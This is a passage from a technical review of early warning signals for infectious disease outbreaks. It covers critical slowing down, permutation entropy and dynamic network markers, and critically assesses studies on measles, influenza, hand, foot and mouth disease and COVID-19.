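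In one simulation study, an animal population died out if it fell below a critical size. All parameters stayed constant, so there was no approaching threshold to detect, but 266 of 1,000 runs still collapsed by chance. Before these collapses, the variance and autocorrelation often rose much more strongly than in runs that survived. A chance collapse has to begin with a string of steps in the same direction, and those steps raise both indicators in the last few time windows.

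Boettiger and Hastings argue that the signal was false even though a collapse followed, because at the time of the forecast the population still tended to return to its normal size and a collapse remained unlikely. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), they add that any large chance deviation shows rising variance, whether or not a transition follows.

A similar thing can happen with infections. Take 1,000 districts where R_eff stays at 0.9, each of which receives four imported cases in a year. In the birth–death–immigration process, a chain started by one case has a 1.5 per cent chance of reaching 20 people infected at once, so about 60 districts will have a cluster of that size. Now suppose the variance rises beforehand in 45 of those 60, because the cluster is already growing, and by chance in a fifth of the rest:

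| | Cluster followed | No cluster followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance rose | 45 | 188 | 233 |
| Variance did not rise | 15 | 752 | 767 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

A researcher who collects the 60 records that ended in a cluster finds a signal in 75 per cent of them. An official who sees a rising variance in a randomly chosen district should expect a cluster only 19 per cent of the time. Bayes' theorem connects the two figures:

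P(cluster | signal) = P(signal | cluster) × P(cluster) / P(signal) = 0.75 × 0.06 / 0.233 = 0.19

All 233 signals are false as evidence of an approaching threshold. This confusion is still common enough that *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), a study of honey bee colonies, sets out the same theorem to guard against it. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review, repeats the caution about choosing records because a transition occurred in them.

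This weakens the malaria result from Kericho. The whooping cough test is less vulnerable to the problem because it included states without a resurgence, and the water flea experiment had controls, as Boettiger and Hastings recommend. Fitting a model also helped in their simulations, where they estimated how fast each of the 266 collapsing populations was drifting towards a bifurcation and found that none of the estimates differed from zero. They warn that the method can still be affected. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), they also found that summary statistics such as the variance can be unreliable even when the system is approaching a bifurcation of the expected kind.

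For epidemics, the problem has a natural limit. A chance cluster below the threshold eventually dies out, whereas the simulated animals never recovered.

### Outbreaks as escapes from a saddle point

During a bifurcation delay, the disease-free state is a saddle point, a steady state that recovers from some disturbances but not others. It recovers from extra births or deaths, but a few infections can dislodge it.

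*Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks* (Kuehn, Zschaler and Gross, 2018) shows how saddle escapes can produce repeated epidemics. In its SIS model, infection spreads through a network of contacts. Susceptible people replace infectious contacts with susceptible ones, more often when infections are common. Quiet periods alternate with sudden outbreaks even though every parameter stays constant. The system isn't drifting towards a bifurcation, so there is no reason to expect critical slowing down before each outbreak.

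Another proposed signal is the slope of the logarithm of the distance between the system's earlier and later states. Near a saddle point, the disturbance that will eventually dominate grows exponentially at a rate λ, so this logarithm starts to rise in a straight line with slope λ. For a one-week infection with an R0 of 1.2, λ is 0.2 a week, so ten infections become about 12, 15 and 18 over the next three weeks. A negative slope means the system is still settling towards the saddle point, and a positive one means it is leaving.

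In the simulated network, this signal appeared in the links between susceptible and infectious people well before it appeared in the number of infectious people. That suggests contact data could be more useful than case counts, if researchers could collect them. But the signal appears only after the escape has begun, and Kuehn and colleagues accept that the disturbance that triggers the escape is unpredictable.

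Kuehn and colleagues tested the method on two-weekly measles reports from 60 British cities between 1944 and 1966. An alarm counted as correct if infections exceeded a tenth of the city's largest outbreak within the next five reports. The predictions were better than chance, but Kuehn and colleagues call the situation "far from ideal". The result is also weak evidence that saddle points were involved, because measles came in recurring waves and a rising count would have helped to predict the next few reports whatever the mechanism.

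### When slowing down should be expected

The order of questions in the hive study also makes sense for epidemics: whether the system could cross a threshold at all, whether crossing it would produce slowing down, whether the available data would show the slowing, and whether the slowing would distinguish the places that cross from those that don't.

Measles in a population with slowly falling immunity largely meets the first two conditions. If R_eff rises by 0.1 a year and infections last two weeks, case numbers keep pace with R_eff until it reaches about 0.94. If R_eff starts at 0.8, the theory holds reasonably well for almost a year and a half. The COVID-19 results of Proverbio and colleagues also suggest that a slow rise helps.

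Any earlier outbreak must also have faded before the time series begins. If R_eff is 0.8 and each infection lasts two weeks, the number of infections decays with a time constant of ten weeks, so 1,000 infections take about 46 weeks to fall to ten. A series that starts sooner will mostly reflect the end of the last outbreak.

Getting adequate data is a harder problem. A town with two imported cases a year and an R_eff of 0.8 has 0.4 infected people on average, so usually nobody is infected and there is nothing to measure. A region with 100 imports a year and the same R_eff averages 19. Combining towns into regions therefore makes a signal possible, provided that imports stay fairly steady and immunity is falling in most of the towns at once. To judge how strongly a rise in the region's variance indicates falling immunity, officials would still need records from similar regions where immunity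 has held steady.

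## Permutation entropy of case counts

Permutation entropy is a model-free measure of how irregular a time series is. Christoph Bandt and Bernd Pompe introduced it in 2002 for general use, outside epidemiology. It uses only the order of neighbouring values, such as whether cases rose twice in a row or rose and then fell.

### Counting patterns

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

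H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has 0.47 bits, and one that always lands heads has none.

For permutation entropy, the outcomes are patterns of high and low values. The analyst chooses a window of data, a pattern length d and a delay. With d = 3 and a delay of one week, every run of three successive weeks shows one of six patterns. In general there are d! (d factorial) patterns. Suppose a district reports 2, 5, 3, 4, 1, 3 and 2 cases in seven weeks:

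| Weeks | Cases | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 2, 5, 3 | Lowest, highest, middle |
| 2–4 | 5, 3, 4 | Highest, lowest, middle |
| 3–5 | 3, 4, 1 | Middle, highest, lowest |
| 4–6 | 4, 1, 3 | Highest, lowest, middle |
| 5–7 | 1, 3, 2 | Lowest, highest, middle |

Two patterns occur twice and one occurs once, so their shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the entropy is 1.52 bits. The maximum, when all six patterns are equally common, is log₂(3!) = 2.58 bits. Dividing by this maximum gives a normalized entropy of 0.59. (With a delay of two weeks, the first pattern would come from weeks 1, 3 and 5.)

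If the district instead reports 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and 34 cases, every run of three weeks shows the same rising pattern and the entropy is zero. It is also zero for 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, because the size of each increase doesn't matter. The entropy is zero again for 34, 21, 13, 8, 5, 3 and 2, because every run of three weeks shows the same falling pattern. An alarm based on low entropy therefore needs another statistic to show whether cases are rising.

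### When the entropy falls

Suppose the irregular series continues with steady growth, to 4, 6, 9, 14, 21 and 32 cases. The normalized entropy over the latest seven weeks is then:

| Week | Cases | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.74 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.74 |
| 11 | 14 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 21 | 0.28 |
| 13 | 32 | 0 |

The entropy goes up at first, because early growth adds new patterns to a window that still contains the old ones. It drops below its week 7 value only in week 11, by which time weekly cases have risen from 2 to 14. With a longer window, the entropy would take longer to respond.

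Reported counts also rise less consistently during real growth when cases are few. If counts follow a Poisson distribution and the expected count rises from 1,000 to 1,100 in a week, the reported count rises about 98 per cent of the time. If the expected count rises from 10 to 11, which is also 10 per cent growth, the reported count rises only about 54 per cent of the time. An outbreak can therefore grow steadily for weeks while the permutation entropy of its case counts stays close to that of random noise.

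Permutation entropy hardly changes as R0 rises toward the epidemic threshold. For a one-week infection, the increase in autocorrelation as R0 goes from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the normalized entropy for d = 3 only from 0.987 to 0.973, if the series is normally distributed and its autocorrelation decays exponentially. Permutation entropy can plausibly detect only an outbreak that has already started.

### Ties and short windows

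For rare diseases, permutation entropy can depend heavily on how the analyst ranks tied counts. Suppose a town reports no cases for seven weeks. If the analyst ranks tied weeks in their original order, every run of three weeks counts as a rise, and the entropy is zero, as it is for explosive growth. If the analyst breaks ties by adding a little random noise, the entropy is usually high. The choice matters most in the years before a disease emerges, when most weeks have no cases.

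Short windows lower the entropy. Seven weeks contain only five runs of three, so the normalized entropy can't exceed 0.90 even if all five have different patterns. By a rough calculation, the entropy of purely random counts falls short of the maximum by 0.1 to 0.15 on average in a ten-week window, and by about 0.02 in a 52-week window. Longer patterns make this worse, because with d = 5 there are 120 possible patterns but a year of weekly data contains only 48 runs of five weeks.

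### Nine diseases in the United States

Scarpino and Petri (2019), in *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks*, used permutation entropy to ask whether epidemic forecasting has a fundamental limit. They defined predictability as one minus the normalized entropy, reasoning that a series with few patterns has more structure for a forecaster to use. Earlier work on ecological models had found that permutation entropy correlated strongly with forecast accuracy.

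They used more than 25 years of weekly state-level US data on chlamydia, dengue, gonorrhoea, hepatitis A, influenza, measles, mumps, polio and whooping cough. They set the delay to one week, tried a range of pattern lengths d and kept the lowest entropy after penalising long patterns. Each window had to be longer than d! weeks, and they checked that the estimate changed by less than 1 per cent as they added data. For each series, they picked 1,000 random starting points and calculated the average predictability in windows of up to about 100 weeks.

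Predictability fell for all nine diseases as the window got longer. The rate of decline was different for each disease, and much of this difference was related to R0. After 16 weeks of data, predictability also differed between diseases and between states. When Scarpino and Petri used each state's entire record as one window, longer records again had lower predictability.

They infer that an "entropy barrier" limits forecasting from case counts alone. For most diseases this barrier lies well beyond the length of a single outbreak, so forecasts within an outbreak should be feasible, but forecasts across several outbreaks may not be. They attribute the barrier to changes in vaccination, behaviour and the pathogen, which alter the process generating the data, so that a long record mixes periods that follow different rules.

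That may be right, but predictability can also fall for simpler reasons. A window that covers only the growth of an outbreak contains a single pattern and has a predictability of 1. If the window also covers an equally long decline, two patterns are about equally common, and predictability drops to about 0.61 although nothing about the disease has changed. The predictability of a sine wave also falls as the window lengthens, until the window covers a full cycle. The bias from short windows adds to this fall, and a check on the change from each added week may miss a slow drift. These effects are largest in windows of a few months and don't easily explain the lower predictability of records that cover decades.

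As a further check, Scarpino and Petri simulated Markov chains, random sequences in which each pattern follows another as often as it did in the data. The chains had higher entropy than the real series, and Scarpino and Petri take this as evidence that the real series have structure beyond these transitions. The difference in entropy is puzzling, because a long chain with the observed transition frequencies should contain each pattern about as often as the data do, and so have nearly the same entropy. Starting the chains from randomly chosen patterns may explain some of the difference.

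These results describe how regular the series are. Scarpino and Petri did not compare the predictability of these nine diseases with the errors of actual forecasts.

### Measles before and after the vaccine

For measles in Texas between 1927 and 1965, the permutation entropy of case counts over one-year windows moved between values typical of random noise and values closer to those of a slightly noisy sine wave. These swings were larger than expected by chance (p < 0.001).

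The permutation entropy of measles case counts in Texas increased significantly after the first measles vaccine was introduced. Scarpino and Petri also compared how often each ordinal pattern occurred in pairs of one-year windows across the United States. These frequencies differed more when one window fell before vaccination and the other after it than when both fell before or both fell after.

They argue that the drop in cases can't explain the increase in permutation entropy, because it doesn't depend on the size of the counts. This is true if every count is divided by the same number. But when measles falls from thousands of cases a week to a handful, chance variation becomes much larger relative to the underlying trend, and ties between weekly counts become common. Vaccination could therefore have raised the entropy just by making measles rare. If immunity later declined, the entropy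 would probably fall again mainly after measles had become common enough for its growth to stand out from the noise.

### A suggestion for detecting epidemics

Scarpino and Petri suggest that permutation entropy "could provide a model-free approach for detecting epidemics", and compare it to the theory-based work by Dibble, Brett, Miller and their colleagues on bifurcation delay. They expect an outbreak to become more predictable as it grows into a large epidemic. They measured predictability but did not build an alarm, so they give no cut-off, lead time or false-alarm rate.

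Their simulations offer some support for the suggestion. They ran an SIR model on changing networks of 1,000 people, with transmission from half to four times the threshold level, and infected five new people whenever an outbreak ended. The chains of infection that kept dying out below the threshold were harder to predict than the waves above it, so a fall in entropy might show that a disease has crossed the threshold.

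Transmission stayed constant within each simulation, so the results don't show how soon the entropy would respond if transmission gradually crossed the epidemic threshold. Contact patterns also affected the entropy, most strongly below the threshold, where case counts were more predictable if people varied in how many others they met. An official comparing two towns could therefore mistake a difference in contact patterns for a difference in distance to the threshold.

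### Which way should the entropy move?

Permutation entropy could serve as a detector because a change in how a system works may change its patterns. In their review *Predictability of Complex Systems*, Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) note that large changes in predictability often accompany large changes in a system or its environment. *Detecting dynamical changes in time series using the permutation entropy* (2004) had already shown that the measure can detect bifurcations in model systems. It used two models and recordings of brain waves, so its results provide little evidence about sparse case reports.

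The direction of the change is less clear. *Permutation Entropy as a Universal Disorder Criterion*, from 2021, argues that permutation entropy rises before tipping points in living systems, from single cells to ecosystems, and that it is about as usable as the traditional indicators of critical slowing down. Steady growth in cases, however, lowers permutation entropy. An analyst can calculate the entropy of a case series without knowing what is happening to the disease, but needs some idea of this to interpret a change.

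### An alarm for COVID-19 trends

The method in *Assessing the strength of case growth trends in the coronavirus pandemic* (Kriston, 2020) is the closest to a working outbreak alarm. Kriston averaged daily COVID-19 cases over seven days and calculated one minus the permutation entropy (d = 3) of the latest 30 averages. A high value means cases have been following a trend.

To set the alarm limits, Kriston simulated 100,000 series of random numbers and smoothed them in the same way, because averaging makes even random numbers look more regular. The score stayed below 0.242 in 99 per cent of these series, so he treated anything above that as a possible trend. He set two higher limits, exceeded by only one random series in 1,000 and one in 10,000, to mark likely and highly probable trends.

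The table compares the date of the first "possible trend" in 2020 with the date on which reported cases passed 15 per 100,000 people per week. For the second US wave, the table uses Kriston's next level, 50, because cases were already above 15 when that wave began.

| Wave | Entropy signal | Cases pass the level | Timing of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, first | 18 March | 17 July | 121 days earlier |
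| Germany, first | 11 March | 21 March | 10 days earlier |
| United States, first | 30 March | 26 March | 4 days later |
| Israel, second | 23 June | 18 June | 5 days later |
| United States, second | 1 July | 21 June | 10 days later |

India's long lead time mostly reflects the size of its population. Fifteen weekly cases per 100,000 people is about 30,000 cases a day in India, and any method that responds to growth would have reacted long before that. In the two second waves, the entropy signal came after the case count had passed its threshold, so it would not have given a surveillance office earlier warning of re-emergence.

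Kriston also tried the relative strength index, which stock traders use to judge the direction and strength of price movements. It gave an earlier signal in all five waves and, unlike the entropy, showed whether cases were rising or falling. He warns that the index can overreact to irregular data. The entropy also gave a misleading signal, in Germany in mid-July, when the trend it had detected was downward.

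The study reports no false-alarm rate on real data. On random numbers, the lowest limit would produce a false signal on about 1 per cent of days, or three to four days a year. Real case counts are autocorrelated even when transmission is steady, so false signals would probably be more frequent. Kriston chose the four countries because their patterns were particularly clear, so they are a poor test of how well the alarm would work elsewhere.

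### Outbreaks as networks of patterns

Permutation entropy depends on how often each pattern occurs but not on which pattern follows which. Herrera-Diestra, Buldú and colleagues (2019), in *Using symbolic networks to analyse dynamical properties of disease outbreaks*, kept this information by turning case series into networks. They used nine weekly series from six countries (four for dengue, three for influenza and two for malaria), each about 12 to 18 years long. With d = 4, each network has up to 24 nodes, one for each pattern. An arrow links each pattern to the one that follows it, weighted by how often that step occurs.

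They then calculated two entropies for each node. The outgoing entropy is zero if the same pattern always follows and close to 1 if many patterns follow equally often. The incoming entropy is the same measure for the patterns that come before. The ratio of outgoing to incoming entropy shows whether the series tends to become more or less orderly after the node's pattern.

Steady rises and steady falls were the most central patterns, especially for dengue and influenza. Malaria's network was more even. Overall, the case counts looked more like random processes with some memory than like the chaotic systems that Herrera-Diestra and colleagues simulated for comparison.

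In principle, a health agency could watch for the steps between patterns that usually lead from irregular fluctuations to steady growth. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the study doesn't define an alarm or report a false-alarm rate. The method also needs far more data than calculating a single entropy value does. Estimating how common the patterns are already requires a series much longer than d! weeks, and with 24 patterns there are several times as many possible steps between them.

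### Choosing a window for wastewater forecasts

*EpiFlow* (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026) uses permutation entropy to choose how much past data a forecasting model should learn from. The system forecasts COVID-19 hospital admissions in Virginia from earlier admissions and the amount of virus in wastewater. The data cover 36 treatment plants from October 2021 to December 2023.

They calculated predictability with d = 3 and d = 4 in windows of many lengths, then chose the shortest window beyond which adding more weeks did not significantly change the average. The chosen windows were 10 to 16 weeks long, depending on the place and time. Since short windows make any series look more predictable, these lengths may partly reflect where that bias levels off.

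Adiga and colleagues also compared the entropy of each window with that of shuffled copies of the same data. This deals well with the bias, because the shuffled windows are equally short. But shuffling destroys the ordinary autocorrelation of case data, so a significant result doesn't mean a surge is coming.

Wastewater data were less predictable than hospital admissions, and smoothing narrowed the gap. But smoothing lowers the permutation entropy even of random numbers, so the forecasts are better evidence that it helped. During surges, the 95 per cent intervals of four-week forecasts contained the true number of admissions 66 per cent of the time when the model used smoothed wastewater data, compared with 43 per cent for a standard model that used only admissions. That is a large improvement, but still far below the intended 95 per cent. The comparison doesn't show how much the choice of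 window contributed, because the competing models also used moving windows.

Researchers have also used permutation entropy to check epidemic models. *Data-driven stochastic reconstruction of dengue epidemic dynamics* (2026) calculates it for dengue cases in India's Imphal West district from 2023 to 2025 and for series reconstructed from a model, to see whether the two are similarly irregular.

### How evenly cases spread across places

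Shannon entropy can also measure how evenly cases are distributed over districts. If four districts have 97, 1, 1 and 1 cases, the entropy is 0.24 bits, equivalent to an even spread over 1.2 districts. With 25 cases each, it is 2 bits, equivalent to four districts. It would also be 2 bits if each district had a single imported case, so the entropy says nothing about how large an outbreak is. (Methods that follow how district counts fluctuate together use different information.)

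In past epidemics this entropy rose as the disease spread. *Estimating the impact of violent events on transmission in Ebola virus disease* found that it rose from 0.99 to 1.88 across health zones in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between August 2018 and April 2019. With natural logarithms, this is equivalent to going from an even spread over 2.7 zones to an even spread over 6.6. *Spread of the plague in Venice, 1630–1631* (Hwang, Srivathsan and colleagues, 2025) found an increase from about 7 parishes to 48 out of 50. *Spatio-Temporal Patterns of the SARS-CoV-2 Epidemic in Germany* applied a similar measure to 400 districts.

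In *Entropy Ratio and Entropy Concentration Coefficient, with Application to the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Bandt (2020) proposed a measure based on relative entropy, which is how far one distribution departs from another. The measure allows comparisons between states and the smaller districts within them. In his COVID-19 data, infections were fairly evenly distributed.

These studies describe the spread of epidemics already under way, and none appears to report an alarm or a false-alarm rate. Officials could use an increase in entropy as a sign that a local outbreak is becoming a regional one. It would be less useful as a warning of the first outbreak, because that outbreak may well begin in one place and make the distribution less even.

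### Entropy over time and between series

The same formula can measure how evenly cases are distributed over time. In a 2009 student project at Rutgers University, Smith and McConvey set out to build an outbreak detector from the entropy of case counts in a moving window, with an algorithm choosing the window and the alarm limit. They noted that earlier groups had seen significant changes in entropy during outbreaks, but gave no detection or false-alarm rates.

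In *Patterns and scales in infectious disease surveillance data*, Soetens (2021) calculated several related entropies over three-year windows for 45 notifiable diseases in the Netherlands from 2003 to 2018, then ranked the diseases by how much their pattern had changed. Diphtheria and leptospirosis had moved towards outbreaks, while mumps and hantavirus had moved away from them. This ranking could help an agency decide which diseases to examine more closely, but a three-year window is too slow to warn of an outbreak that develops in weeks. Soetens did not test an outbreak alarm, so there is no false-alarm rate.

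Transfer entropy measures how much the past of one series reduces uncertainty about the next value of another, beyond what the second series' own past does. *The limits of human mobility traces to predict the spread of COVID-19* (2023) used it, with a correction for short series, to test how much information mobility data provide about later cases and deaths. *Causality Analysis for COVID-19 among Countries Using Effective Transfer Entropy* used it to map which of 70 countries' epidemics helped to predict which others.

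Such a map could show a health agency which neighbours to watch, but it doesn't warn of an outbreak, and neither study appears to give a false-alarm rate. Two places can also seem linked because the same seasonal cycle drives both epidemics. *The limitations of non-mechanistic methods for characterizing pathogen-pathogen interactions*, a 2026 simulation study of how one pathogen affects another, therefore includes that cycle in its calculation of transfer entropy.

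## Fluctuations across networks of districts

A time series of cases from one place usually needs to cover years before its variance or autocorrelation is informative. Dynamic network markers are meant to work with a few weeks of data by combining case counts from many districts. The idea comes from molecular biology, where researchers look for a group of genes or proteins that becomes unstable shortly before a patient's disease gets worse. In the epidemic version, districts replace genes and case counts replace gene activity.

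Near a transition, a leading group of districts should change in three ways:

- Their counts fluctuate more.
- Their counts correlate more closely with one another.
- Their counts correlate less with those of the other districts.

### Why a group should stand out

Proverbio and colleagues trace the method to the theory of leading eigenvalues. Near a bifurcation, one pattern of disturbance fades much more slowly than the others (critical slowing down), so fluctuations in that pattern grow.

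Suppose the count in each of two districts is the sum of a shared fluctuation with variance V and independent noise with variance 1. Each count then has standard deviation √(V + 1), and the correlation between them is V/(V + 1). As V rises from 1 to 9, the standard deviation rises from 1.4 to 3.2 and the correlation from 0.5 to 0.9. Suppose a third district does not share this fluctuation, and its count has variance 1 and a fixed covariance of 0.5 with each of the other two. Its correlation with them falls from 0.35 to 0.16 over the same rise in V, because their standard deviations have grown.

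The fall in correlation with outsiders is the sign least likely to appear in epidemics. If people travel between all the districts, every district takes some part in the slowest pattern, so there may be no outsiders. The wards of a single city are unlikely to include any.

### The score for four districts

The composite score multiplies the group's average standard deviation by the ratio of two average correlations:

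I = SD_in × PCC_in / PCC_out

PCC is the Pearson correlation coefficient, "in" refers to pairs inside the group, and "out" to pairs with one member outside it. Take four invented districts, with A and B as the group:

| District | Cases, weeks 1–5 | Cases, weeks 11–15 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 2, 1, 2 | 1, 4, 2, 6, 7 |
| B | 3, 3, 1, 2, 1 | 2, 4, 1, 5, 8 |
| C | 2, 3, 2, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 2, 3, 2 |
| D | 3, 2, 2, 1, 2 | 2, 3, 1, 2, 2 |
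| SD_in | 0.76 | 2.36 |
| PCC_in | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| PCC_out | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Score | 0.52 | 8.2 |

The score rises about sixteenfold. But cases in A and B are also growing, and a trend alone can look like a signal, as in a single series. For example, if one district has 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 cases and another has 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, their correlation is 1. The Japanese studies below divide the counts by the number of clinics but do not remove the trend. If all four districts grow together, the two correlations are about equal and the score is essentially a standard deviation.

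### Influenza in Tokyo and Hokkaido

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018) presented the first influenza version in *Detecting early‐warning signals of influenza outbreak based on dynamic network marker*. They used weekly clinic records from 23 wards of Tokyo and 30 districts of Hokkaido between 2009 and 2016, in five-week windows. A doubling of the score usually counts as a signal.

They also introduced a "landscape" version, which avoids having to find the leading group. It gives each ward its own score, calculated from that ward and its neighbours:

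I = |ΔSD_in| × (|ΔPCC_in| + |ΔPCC_out|)

Here Δ is the average change since the previous week. If the standard deviation changes by 0.5, the correlations inside the neighbourhood by 0.2 and those with the outside by 0.1, the score is 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15. Because the formula ignores signs, the score is the same whether fluctuations grow or shrink, but the landscape shows where change begins. In 2014, the first signal came from Tokyo's Chuo ward, nine weeks before the city's peak.

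The marker gave a signal before every seasonal peak in Tokyo and before six of seven in Hokkaido, four weeks ahead on average. "Outbreak" here means the week with the most patients, so the lead times are measured to the peak rather than to onset.

### Spanning trees and shortest paths

Later versions by some of the same researchers are meant to ignore purely local disturbances. They treat districts as points on a map and weight each link between neighbours by the change in the two districts' standard deviation times the change in their correlation.

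In *Real-Time Forecast of Influenza Outbreak Using Dynamic Network Marker*, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2020) add up the weights in the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all districts with the lowest total weight. If the links between three districts have weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 5, the tree keeps the first two and the score is 0.3. One abnormal link therefore can't trigger a warning as long as the districts it joins are also connected through low-weight links. For Tokyo in 2010, a version without the tree gave an extra signal far ahead of the peak, and using the tree removed that signal.

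The shortest-path version in *Detecting the outbreak of influenza based on the shortest path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) measures four routes across the city, such as from the northernmost ward to the southernmost, and scales each link by passenger traffic. It raises an alarm only when all four routes triple in length within a week, and gives a mild warning if only three do.

### Hand, foot and mouth disease

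Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying pre-outbreak signals of hand, foot and mouth disease*, applied the landscape version to a childhood infection that returns every year in Japan. They compared each week's total score with the average of all earlier weeks. In Tokyo, a fivefold increase triggered an orange warning, and an eightfold increase triggered a red one, meant for large outbreaks. They set each region's thresholds from its historical records.

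| Version and disease | Region and years | Peaks with a warning | Average lead to the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, influenza | Tokyo, 2009–2016 | All | 4 weeks |
| | Hokkaido, 2009–2016 | 6 of 7 | |
| Spanning tree, influenza | Tokyo, 2009–2019; Hokkaido, 2011–2015; Osaka, 2012–2017 | All | 4 weeks |
| Shortest path, influenza | Tokyo, 2010–2019 | 9 of 9 | 4 weeks |
| | Hokkaido, 2009–2018 | All | 6 weeks |
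| Landscape, hand, foot and mouth disease | Tokyo, 2009–2018 | All | 5 weeks |
| | Hokkaido, 2009–2018 | 9 of 10 | |
| | Osaka, 2012–2018 | 5 of 7 | |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the misses in Osaka to its small network of 11 wards. The three influenza studies reuse many of the same seasons, so they do not independently confirm one another.

None of these studies reports how many false alarms the marker raised. Their design makes false alarms hard to count, because every year's peak counts as an outbreak. In 2010, too few children fell ill in Tokyo to trigger the official alert for hand, foot and mouth disease, but a warning that year still counts as a success. The landscape and shortest-path procedures also stop at the first alarm.

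For influenza in Tokyo, the reported AUC was 0.898 for the shortest-path marker and 0.8396 for logistic regression. For hand, foot and mouth disease, it was 0.883 for the landscape marker and again 0.8396 for logistic regression. Logistic regression is unlikely to have the same AUC to four decimal places for two different diseases, so somebody should recalculate these comparisons before anyone relies on them.

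### An alarm in the middle of the rise

The lead times in the shortest-path paper suggest that the marker may detect the period of fastest growth. To judge whether a lead time was suitable, Chen and colleagues calculated the average interval between the week of fastest growth and the peak, which was 4.6 weeks in Tokyo and 6.6 in Hokkaido. Their alarms came at close to the same time, on average 4.4 weeks before the peak in Tokyo and about six weeks before it in Hokkaido.

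So the typical alarm came at about the time cases were rising fastest. If "fastest" means the largest weekly increase, a bell-shaped epidemic has by then reached about 60 per cent of its peak. R_eff must already have been above 1 for some time, so the alarm comes too late to warn of onset.

### Does the marker beat a calendar?

The 2018 study by Chen and colleagues describes Tokyo's influenza peaks from 2010 to 2015 as "quite regular", around early January. An alarm every 1 December would have come about five weeks before such a peak. It would have succeeded in six of the seven seasons from 2009 to 2015, the same success rate as the marker had in Hokkaido, and missed only the 2009 pandemic, which peaked in autumn.

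None of the studies compares a marker with a fixed calendar date, and nobody else appears to have done so. The studies compare their markers with logistic regression, support vector machines (another kind of trained classifier) and other versions of the marker. The shortest-path paper's measure of accuracy requires only that the alarm come before the peak, so a fixed date early enough in autumn would probably score 100 per cent in ordinary seasons.

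That paper's other measure, the "S-index", is harder to do well on. It is the average squared difference between each year's lead time and the 4.6-week target, so lower is better. In Tokyo, the shortest-path marker scored 1.15, the landscape version 14.8 and the plain sum of all link weights 23.4. If the standard deviation of the peak date were three weeks, a well-chosen fixed date would score about 9, which is better than the landscape version but clearly worse than the shortest-path marker.

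It is hard to tell from the paper how much the timing of the peaks really varies. Its table lists the nine Tokyo peaks between week 26 and week 41, a range too wide to predict them from a fixed calendar date. But the paper's years start on 1 April, so week 26 would be in late September. The table gives that week as the peak for 2018–19, whereas Yang and colleagues report that influenza reports across Japan reached a record that season in the week of 21–27 January. The lead times may still be right even if these week numbers are wrong.

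Even if the marker clearly outperformed a calendar-based alarm, that would prove little about network fluctuations. An alarm triggered by rapid growth would also precede the peak by a fairly steady interval, and it would have detected the early pandemic wave of 2009. The marker therefore needs to outperform a simple growth alarm as well.

For hand, foot and mouth disease, the year can even help to predict the size of an outbreak. Tokyo had large outbreaks in 2011, 2013, 2015 and 2017. By 2015, a forecaster could have issued a red warning every second summer without looking at any ward's data. A fair test would measure whether the marker adds anything to that rule.

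### Outbreaks without a season

COVID-19 tests the method on a disease whose outbreaks are harder to predict from the time of year. In *Forecasting the COVID-19 transmission in Italy based on the minimum spanning tree*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied the spanning-tree marker to daily cases in Italy's regions from February to November 2020. They raised an alarm when the score doubled.

For the first wave, the alarm came on 6 March, 15 days before the peak in daily cases but only three days before the government announced a national lockdown. In the autumn, infections began to spread faster from early October. The marker classed 12 October as normal and identified the pre-outbreak stage by 20 October, about ten days before what Dong and colleagues regard as the explosive rise. A support vector machine gave its alarm on 28 September. Dong and colleagues dismiss that date as too early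 to be of practical use, but it looks like the better one for a warning of onset.

The tree also highlighted groups of regions around Lombardy and Campania in late October. Over the next month, cumulative cases rose by 155 per cent in Lombardy and 274 per cent in Campania. Cases also rose by more than 200 per cent in Tuscany and Umbria, which lay between the two groups, so the tree did not separate fast-growing regions from the rest very well.

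Li, Ma and Liu (2022), in *A novel method to detect the early warning signal of COVID-19 transmission*, added a short-term forecast. Their score measures how much the forecast would change each region's fluctuations and its correlations with its neighbours, and combines these changes using Shannon entropy. The method signals a warning when the score differs significantly from its earlier values.

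Li and colleagues also checked the alarms against the reproduction number, which the Japanese studies did not do. At the time of the alarm, it was 0.85 in Germany, 1.04 in Canada, 1.03 in Spain, 0.99 in the Netherlands and 0.81 in Italy. This is closer to testing whether the alarms warn of the epidemic threshold, but the test is weak because COVID-19's reproduction number was often near 1 anyway. The German series begins on 28 June 2021, only five days before the alarm on 3 July, so there are very few earlier values for comparison. Li and colleagues also used different smoothing and forecasting settings for different countries.

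### Countries linked by flights

*Complex network analysis techniques* (Fragua, Jiménez-Martín and Mateos, 2023) compares dynamic network markers with simpler network statistics across 46 European countries from 15 February to 1 May 2020. The simpler statistics come from a network that links two countries if their daily changes in cases correlated strongly enough over the previous 14 days. They are the number of links and the density (the share of possible links that exist). Some versions of the network also use flight data to decide which links to keep.

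They discarded the dynamic network markers. The shortest-path and landscape versions produced several series at once, which made the results hard to interpret. The spanning-tree version gave a single series but missed some of the main peaks in cases, and the heights of its own peaks didn't match the number of cases that followed. One that preceded about 40,000 daily cases was half as high as another that preceded about 30,000. Judging the method by peak height is a little unfair, because it was designed to jump before an outbreak, not to imitate the case curve, so the missed peaks are a more serious failing.

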